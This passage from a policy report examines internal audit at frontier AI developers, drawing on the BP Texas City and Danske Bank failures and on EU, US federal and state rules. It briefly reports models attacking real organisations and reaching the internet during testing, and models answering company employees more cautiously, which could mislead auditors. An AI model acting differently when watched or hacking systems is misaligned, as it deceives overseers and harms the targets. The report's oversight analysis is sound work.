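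BP later moved the audits to a separate group, planned to hire about half of the auditors from outside and doubled the fieldwork to ten days. The new group would check whether refineries had fixed the problems and report late fixes to the group chief executive. The panel expected these changes to help a great deal if BP made and maintained them. Nearly all of them would suit a frontier developer.

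### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank's internal auditors first missed an enormous problem at the bank's Estonian branch and later exposed it. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of the branch's foreign customers, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries. The law firm Bruun & Hjejle investigated for the bank and expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious (*Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch*, 2018). The firm also advised Danske on other matters and didn't describe the investigation as fully independent.

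#### Three years of reassurance

From 2011 to 2013, the internal auditors' reports on the branch were generally positive. In August 2013, an audit led by local auditors rated the branch's checks on foreign customers "reasonable", the second-best of four ratings, but noted several issues that needed improvement. The branch had its own computer system, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian, which made it hard for head office to see what was happening. According to KYC360's *Lessons for financial crime professionals*, the branch's auditors also weren't fully part of the group's internal audit department.

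The bank also used the favourable audits to reassure others. When the Danish FSA, Denmark's financial regulator, passed on concerns from its Estonian counterpart, the bank replied that internal auditors had examined the branch's money-laundering controls in autumn 2011 and found them satisfactory. That audit was weak, but the bank could present it as evidence. The regulator wasn't satisfied and asked for more.

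#### The alarm in 2014

In December 2013, an employee at the branch reported that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. The group's internal auditors investigated, this time using only staff from outside the branch. They confirmed some of the allegations within about two weeks, and in February 2014 they spent four days on site. An employee told three of them that the branch didn't identify the real owners behind some accounts because doing so could cause problems for the clients if the Russian authorities asked for information.

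The auditors took only a few weeks to find what earlier audits had missed for years. This time they had a specific allegation to test and no local ties, and both probably mattered. The case supports Schuett's suggestion that internal auditors should hear from whistleblowers. It also suggests that a developer should sometimes send auditors who have never worked with the team they are auditing.

Executives took the findings seriously at first. On the day they saw the draft conclusions, the chief executive suggested considering an immediate stop to new business and a controlled end to existing business. Two days later, a working group agreed on six actions. Bruun & Hjejle describe how these and related plans then lost much of their force:

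- The auditors had recommended a full independent review of all the foreign customers. The branch reviewed only its corporate customers, with relationship managers writing memos on their own clients and a branch committee deciding whom to keep.
- The working group heard that the business with intermediaries, who moved money for unknown clients, had "fully closed down". Some of the intermediaries continued to make payments.
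- Nobody properly investigated the whistleblower's allegations, and the investigators found no evidence that the bank had reported the matter to any regulator.

A few months later, people at head office seemed to think the situation was under control, and the directors again received unfounded reassurance. The branch closed the last of these accounts only in early 2016, almost two years after the auditors warned about them. By then, the Estonian regulator had carried out a highly critical inspection and the branch had lost its remaining partner bank for dollar payments.

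The bank eventually realised that all three lines had failed, at both the branch and head office. This gives some support to Arndorfer and Minto. The branch's managers trusted its procedures, compliance staff reassured the board, and auditors added their approval, so the directors heard the same mistake from several apparently separate sources.

### What carries over to AI developers

Audits fail in four ways in these cases. The auditors may not look in the right place, may not understand what they see, or may not get the finding to somebody with the power to act. Or that person may hear about the problem and not fix it.

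| | Texas City | Danske Bank | A similar failure at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to look | One-week audits covered only part of the site | Local auditors led the 2013 audit of foreign customers | Nobody checks a supplier's test environment |
| Failure to understand | Auditors missed a gap in the hazard studies | Auditors rated inadequate checks as "reasonable" | Auditors accept a dangerous-capability test that is too easy |
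| Failure to report | Managers merged the refineries' results | Directors heard that the problem was under control | The board sees only an overall completion rate |
| Failure to act | The same overdue tests appeared in audit after audit | The branch reviewed its own customers | Executives postpone a fix until after the next release |

More auditors and a better plan can help when auditors fail to look for a problem, and specialists can help when they fail to understand it. A direct line to the board can fix a failure to report it. These measures are not enough if the people in charge would rather accept the risk. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* quotes Trevor Kletz, a process safety expert who thought that industrial accidents happen because people "do not use available knowledge".

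#### Acting and reporting

Failure to act is the problem that carries over most directly to AI companies, because it has little to do with the technology. AI developers are under pressure to release models quickly, much as BP's refineries were under pressure to cut costs. According to the employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, the company responded much as BP had. Delays also do more harm when the product changes quickly, because a developer that takes a year to fix a safeguard may release several more models in the meantime.

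Failure to report may be easier for frontier developers to avoid, because most have fewer sites and fewer layers of management than BP, where information passed from the refinery through regional and divisional managers to the group. But executives at a small company can still hide a serious problem in an overall figure. If a developer has completed 97 of 100 safety actions, the directors need to know whether leaving any of the other three undone would let somebody steal the model weights.

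#### Looking and understanding

Failure to look is a bigger problem for AI developers than it was for BP, because they have new systems to audit each year, while BP ran the same kinds of tower for decades. Gomez and colleagues note that the computing power used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. BP's three-year cycle of process safety audits would span about ten major model releases. A developer's auditors could follow every rule in last year's plan and still miss a system that didn't exist when they wrote the plan.

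Poor understanding of the risks is probably the most serious difference between auditing a frontier AI developer and auditing a refinery. BP's auditors could compare a refinery with federal rules, engineering codes and a long record of earlier accidents, and engineers already knew that towers could overflow. Auditors at a frontier developer have few accepted criteria, and nobody has a complete list of what a new model can do.

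Models may also behave differently when tested, unlike a tower, which fills in the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Transluce found that models answer AI company employees more cautiously, which could mislead internal auditors in particular.

One of an auditor's basic safeguards is that somebody else can repeat the work. This safeguard is weaker if a model recognises a test and behaves well, because a second auditor who repeats the test will get the same misleading result. Auditors should therefore also look at records of real use, and ask specialists to vary the test so that the model is unlikely to recognise it.

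Auditors at AI companies have one important advantage over BP's because software leaves more complete records. Nobody could rerun an old start-up at Texas City to see what would have happened if the gauge had worked. Internal auditors with the right access could replay a model's earlier runs, as Anthropic could when it investigated its test-environment incidents.

### Evidence from the developers themselves

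There is almost no direct evidence on how well internal audit works at frontier AI developers, including whether it can find dangerous failures. Most of these developers didn't mention internal audit in their safety frameworks in 2025.

Most of the public evidence is about other kinds of checking. Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR and Anthropic's own stress testers suggest that skilled people with good access can find weaknesses in a developer's argument, but neither group is an internal audit function.

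Incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are more informative about ordinary controls. Anthropic's 2026 incidents resulted from an open internet connection in a test environment that nobody had verified was closed. At OpenAI, people had noticed warning signs and raised them before the Hugging Face attack, so that case looks more like a failure to act than a failure to check. Neither case shows that an auditor would have found the problem in time.

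Developers could start to fill this gap by saying, after each serious incident, whether internal auditors had examined the control that failed. If they had, the developer could publish the date, the conclusion and what management did about any findings. If they hadn't, it could explain why the control wasn't in the audit plan. After a few years, outsiders could see which of the four failures was most common.

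Frontier AI companies could measure how much their internal auditors miss by planting harmless faults, such as an expired approval or a disabled monitoring rule, and counting how many the auditors find. If they find 14 out of 20, the board can estimate that they detect about 70% of faults of that kind. The test would provide little evidence about how well they detect faults that nobody thought to plant.

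Another way to estimate how many faults an audit misses is to have two teams audit the same controls separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults, so the total would be about 20. Together the teams have found 16 different faults, so they have probably both missed about four.

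This estimate is too optimistic if both teams tend to miss the same things. At Texas City, specialists studied the hazards of the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, and all three times they missed the danger of overfilling the tower, so comparing the studies would not have revealed it. A developer that uses this method should choose teams with different training and methods, and preferably from different employers.

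## What regulators can require and rely on

A government could require AI developers to have internal auditors, and its regulators could then use the auditors' findings. So far, the rules for frontier AI do little of either. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, but a developer can follow it without an internal audit function.

### The assurance duty in the EU Code

Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter concerns who answers for systemic risk inside a company. *AI Act Documents*, which reproduces the text, lists four responsibilities that a developer has to assign:

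- **Oversight:** overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks from its models and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping with the risk processes and keeping watch over them.
- **Assurance:** telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the processes and measures are adequate.

This is close to the Three Lines Model with the board at the top. Developers may divide the work to suit their structure, but the Code describes one arrangement that counts as compliance. In that arrangement, a board committee is responsible for oversight, and the executives who run research or products own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or products. Somebody such as a chief audit executive provides assurance, with support from "an internal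 audit function, or equivalent" and from outside assurance where appropriate.

Internal audit is therefore an example of how to comply. A developer can decline to sign the Code, sign it and divide the responsibilities differently, or argue that another team is equivalent. At smaller companies, the board may assess the processes itself from time to time.

The Code is also vague about how independent assurance providers must be. It bars the monitoring executive from running research but has no similar rule for the assurance provider. OpenAI's legal and compliance reviews might count as an equivalent, although the legal department helps to maintain the rules under review. The Code is similarly loose about outside providers. The glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an "independent external" party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence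 on the developer, but Commitment 8 specifies only "external assurance", so an audit firm that depends on one developer for its income could qualify.

The word "adequacy" leaves another gap, because a developer could read the duty narrowly and check only whether its controls are well designed, not whether people follow them.

Internal auditors can still use the Code. It requires the board to oversee whether people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A head of audit who can't get the test logs, or the computing time to repeat a test, could cite this rule to the directors. Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper partly to inform guidance on Commitment 8, and guidance could close most of these gaps by defining "equivalent".

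### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Nvidia and Meta aren't on the list, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must demonstrate compliance by other means.

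Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information and access to models, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million.

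These penalties are for breaking the Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act doesn't mention internal audit, so the European Commission couldn't fine a developer merely for lacking it. The Commission could ask a signatory how it meets Commitment 8, and would probably do so informally at first. It calls its regular talks with developers, known as technical compliance dialogues, the "first tool of choice".

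The AI Office's access to internal audit reports is less clear than its access to external ones. The Model Report that a developer gives the AI Office by the time of release must include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, subject to confidentiality. No similar requirement covers internal audit reports. But the AI Office can ask for records of the processes and key decisions behind a developer's risk assessment and mitigation. The Code counts the arrangements under Commitment 8 as a form of mitigation, so the AI Office could probably ask for internal audit reports too.

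The first big test of the Commission's powers concerns models that attacked real organisations while they were being tested. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). But the Act exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. If it doesn't, a company's own auditors may be the only people with a standing right to examine what its models do during testing.

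The Code's reporting deadlines have a related weakness. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, but the company discovered it only in July. Even if the rule applied, the regulator would have received no report for half a year. Regulators who rely on companies to report incidents therefore also depend on them to notice incidents, and internal auditors can test how well a company does this.

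### The White House accord

The American accord asks for more than the EU Code and has nothing behind it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
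2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The second layer describes most of what an internal audit function does. The fourth gives the team a way to reach the board and treats the team's members as auditors. The accord doesn't specify who hires them, who can dismiss them or whether they can audit controls they built. Desai's complaint that the accord leaves independence undefined was about outside auditors, but it applies equally to the internal team.

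The companies agreed on dates on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable that the White House published:

| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to "monitor model safety" | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
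| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The first line no longer mentions checking controls. A team that "monitors model safety" could be an ordinary safety team that reads models' outputs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. OpenAI already had such monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and the test continued after an alert. Under the December wording, a developer could meet the deadline by renaming its existing safety team.

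This may be only a loose summary, since the September text still stands. A company can remove the doubt by publishing the team's charter and saying who appoints its head.

The dates are also in an odd order. The auditors arrive by the end of December, but the minimum standards for the controls aren't due until a month later, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Until then, an auditor will have little to audit against except the company's safety framework. Stan points out that the external auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also doesn't specify how deep an audit must go, so an audit could be at any of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

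Companies face no penalties for missing the task force's deadlines, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". President Trump has called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he is also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he hasn't said who would sit on it.

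The promises may still have some legal effect. A company that announced an internal audit team and an external auditor but had neither could face claims that it had misled customers or investors. But such claims would succeed only if the announcement were plainly false, which it would not be if the company had a weak team and a lenient auditor.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, while public bodies get powers to verify what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

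The main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for ensuring staff carry it out, and its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

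None of this requires an internal or external audit. A developer could comply by describing a committee of executives and explaining that it occasionally uses outside evaluators. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it. An earlier draft of the state's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

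SB 53 makes voluntary commitments in a developer's framework enforceable. If the framework says that internal auditors will review the developer's capability tests every year, skipping a review breaks the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That liability also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the commitment out of the framework.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could be valuable because outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage. But the company writes them, and nobody independent has to check them. An internal auditor could compare each summary with the full assessment before the company sends it.

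The law helps internal checking most clearly by protecting whistleblowers. It covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. An internal auditor who works on these risks would probably count as such an employee, which would give some legal backing to Schuett's idea of auditors as a contact for whistleblowers. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those who can receive these reports.

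Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. They must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, which is one of the few rules in AI law that require companies to tell their boards about problems. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must keep it from that person.

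New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now follows SB 53 closely. Developers must publish a framework and describe their internal governance and use of third parties, but they don't have to have an audit. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report unlawful conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

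| | Internal audit | Outside assessment | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | One option for giving assurance | External assurance "as appropriate", besides outside evaluation of many models | It may have to prove compliance another way; fines for breaking the AI Act |
| White House accord | A team that checks controls, or "monitors model safety" | An external auditor or evaluator | No penalty |
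| SB 53 | No duty; the company describes its governance | No duty; the company describes its approach | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No duty; the company describes its governance | No duty; the company describes its approach | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### Stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange's rule on internal audit requires a function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's "risk management processes and system of internal control". This wording is broad enough to cover the theft of a model's weights or a flawed test of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. But the rule doesn't list subjects that auditors must examine, and a newly listed company usually has urgent accounting work. A listed company can outsource the function to any firm except the one that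 audits its accounts.

Few frontier developers have to follow the rule. Anthropic chose Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also trade. Nasdaq proposed a similar requirement in 2013 but withdrew it within months, after companies objected to the cost.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies listed on either exchange and requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon has little bearing on those controls. If a safety failure led to large lawsuits, the company would have to account for the cost correctly, but the Act wouldn't require it to check whether anyone had tested the safeguard that failed. When investors read that a developer's internal controls are effective, they therefore learn only about its financial reporting.

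An exchange or securities regulator could use a listing rule to address AI safety by requiring companies to disclose whether their internal audit plan covers catastrophic risk. This would be a modest change, and investors would no longer have to guess.

### How bank supervisors use internal audit

Bank supervisors have spent decades working out how far to trust a company's own auditors. They assess the audit function first, then decide how much of its work to use.

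The Basel Committee's *The internal audit function in banks* (2012) says supervisors should regularly assess whether a bank's internal audit function has enough standing and authority and follows sound principles. They should report any weaknesses to the board and require it to fix them. They should also talk regularly with the auditors about the risks each side sees and how the bank has responded to known problems. A bank that removes its head of internal audit should discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

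The US Federal Reserve applied a similar approach in its 2013 guidance for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Its examiners decide whether the audit function is effective, which involves looking at the audit plan, the staff's skills and a sample of their working papers. If it is, the examiners may rely on some of its work, depending on the type of activity and how risky it is. Otherwise, they have to do more of the testing themselves.

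Relying on internal audit gives a bank's supervisor access to the work of far more people than it could send itself, since a large bank may have hundreds of internal auditors. The supervisor can also learn about the bank from the quality of its internal audit, because executives who understaff it or ignore its findings probably treat other controls the same way.

The approach doesn't prevent every failure. In 2022, the Federal Reserve told Silicon Valley Bank that its internal audit, risk management and board oversight all had serious weaknesses. The bank collapsed less than a year later, in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen problems but hadn't acted with enough force or speed.

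A company can also cite a weak internal audit to reassure a regulator, as Danske Bank tried to do with the Danish regulator. A regulator should therefore see the report itself, including its scope and the evidence behind it, and not accept management's account of what the auditors concluded.

### What an AI regulator would need

An AI regulator can't copy this method until developers have internal audit functions to assess. The simplest rule would require the largest developers to have one, with a charter that covers catastrophic risk and a head whom only the board can appoint or dismiss. The regulator would also need to see the audit plan, the reports and the working papers, and to meet the head of audit without executives present.

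A regulator that relied on internal audit would have to check the auditors' work, which takes people who can judge it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. A regulator short of staff has more reason to rely on internal audit but is less able to do so safely, because the specialists who could test a model are the same ones who could tell whether an auditor had tested it properly.

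Suppose a developer's auditors have passed 40 controls and the regulator has time to recheck eight of them, chosen at random. If five of the 40 conclusions are wrong, the chance that all eight rechecks come out clean is:

(35/40) × (34/39) × (33/38) × … × (28/33) ≈ 0.31

The regulator therefore has about a 69% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only one conclusion is wrong, the chance drops to 8/40, or 20%. Random rechecks are a reasonable way to find out whether the audit team is careless, but they are likely to miss a single wrong conclusion about the control that protects the weights. The regulator should test a few controls of that kind itself every time and use random rechecks for the rest.

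Some of the powers already exist in Europe. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access the developer's employees have. It can appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. These powers are mainly for evaluating models and punishing breaches. Routine supervision of a company's controls would need something more like the Basel principles, with regular meetings and the authority to tell a board that its auditors aren't good enough.

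New York may be well placed to assess developers' internal audit functions, because its RAISE Act office will sit in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Some of the department's examiners already know how to assess such functions, although they would need help with the AI models. The act doesn't require developers to have an internal audit function, so for now examiners could only ask whether one exists.

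### Would auditors write less candidly?

An auditor who knows that a regulator will read her report has reasons to soften it. A blunt finding could lead to a fine, and the company's lawyers may want to edit it first. They might also ask her to deliver the worst findings in person, or route the audit through the legal department so that the company can claim privilege over the report. The board would then get a worse report because the regulator wanted a copy. Rittenberg's surveys show that auditors already face pressure to change findings, and the regulator's access would give executives another argument for changing them.

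Banks have long faced this problem, and US law eases part of it. A bank that gives its supervisor a privileged document keeps the privilege against everyone else, so shareholders can't obtain the document merely because an examiner has read it. Supervisors also keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential. Auditors still have to worry about how the supervisor will react, but they needn't write with a future lawsuit in mind each time they share a report.

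The US Environmental Protection Agency has dealt with the fear of fines more directly. Under a policy from 2000, a company can avoid the part of a penalty based on the violation's seriousness if it finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. The agency also doesn't routinely ask for companies' audit reports.

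An AI regulator should probably adopt the leniency but still ask for audit reports. Not asking for them makes sense when there are thousands of factories and a missed violation usually does limited damage. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a regulator that waits for them to disclose a problem with the security of their model weights may not hear about it until the weights have been stolen. The regulator could read the reports and promise not to base fines on problems that the auditors found and the company fixed on time, while reserving its harshest penalties for companies that changed or hid a finding.

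A regulator could also look for signs that the reports were becoming less candid. If the working papers describe an emergency account that gives access to the model weights and the final report mentions only "opportunities to strengthen access governance", somebody has softened the finding. Nobody seems to have measured how much regulators' access changes what auditors write. There is a real risk that it makes reports less candid, but without access regulators would have to rely on reports they have never seen.

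### Why governments might test models themselves

Some risks may be too large to leave to internal and external auditors alone. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that a credible system needs rigorous evaluation by the developer, independent assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most consequential risks. Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release, because these models may have new capabilities, people understand their risks less well, and governments have expertise and sensitive data that are especially useful for testing them.

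To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is secret. Government testers can have access to it. A developer's internal auditors usually don't, so they can confirm that a test took place but usually can't know whether the test included the right questions.

A public tester also doesn't depend on the developer for fees or future work. If testing is compulsory, the developer can't choose a more lenient tester or end the arrangement after a bad result. Microsoft wants governments to use methods industry has already developed but keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions. It also wants them to have the power to impose safeguards and limits based on test results, since the tests would otherwise be only advisory.

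Microsoft has a commercial interest in which models are regulated, because a rule for only the most advanced ones would cost the leading companies more than those just behind them. But the argument about secret knowledge doesn't depend on who makes it, and Microsoft is asking for regulation of its own industry.

Government testing shares the main limits of other external evaluation. A test before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company or during training, and the 2026 incidents all happened during tests. Testing also doesn't show how many employees can copy the weights. Testers can cause harm too, as the UK's AI Security Institute learned from its test of Claude Mythos 5. In Europe, the Commission can require a developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's access to a model. This keeps the developer from learning what the tests are, but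 while the logs are off, the company's auditors can't see who did what with some of its most sensitive property. Someone independent of the testers should check their security.

A government that tests models would also need the developer's internal auditors to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company released, that the safeguards it saw are still on a month later, and that the company isn't already running a stronger, untested version internally. Internal auditors can check these things all year, while government testers can't always be on site. A regulator that has first assessed the auditors could reasonably accept much of what they report on the first two points. It should be more cautious about the third, because a company that wanted to hide a model from the government would probably hide it from its auditors too.
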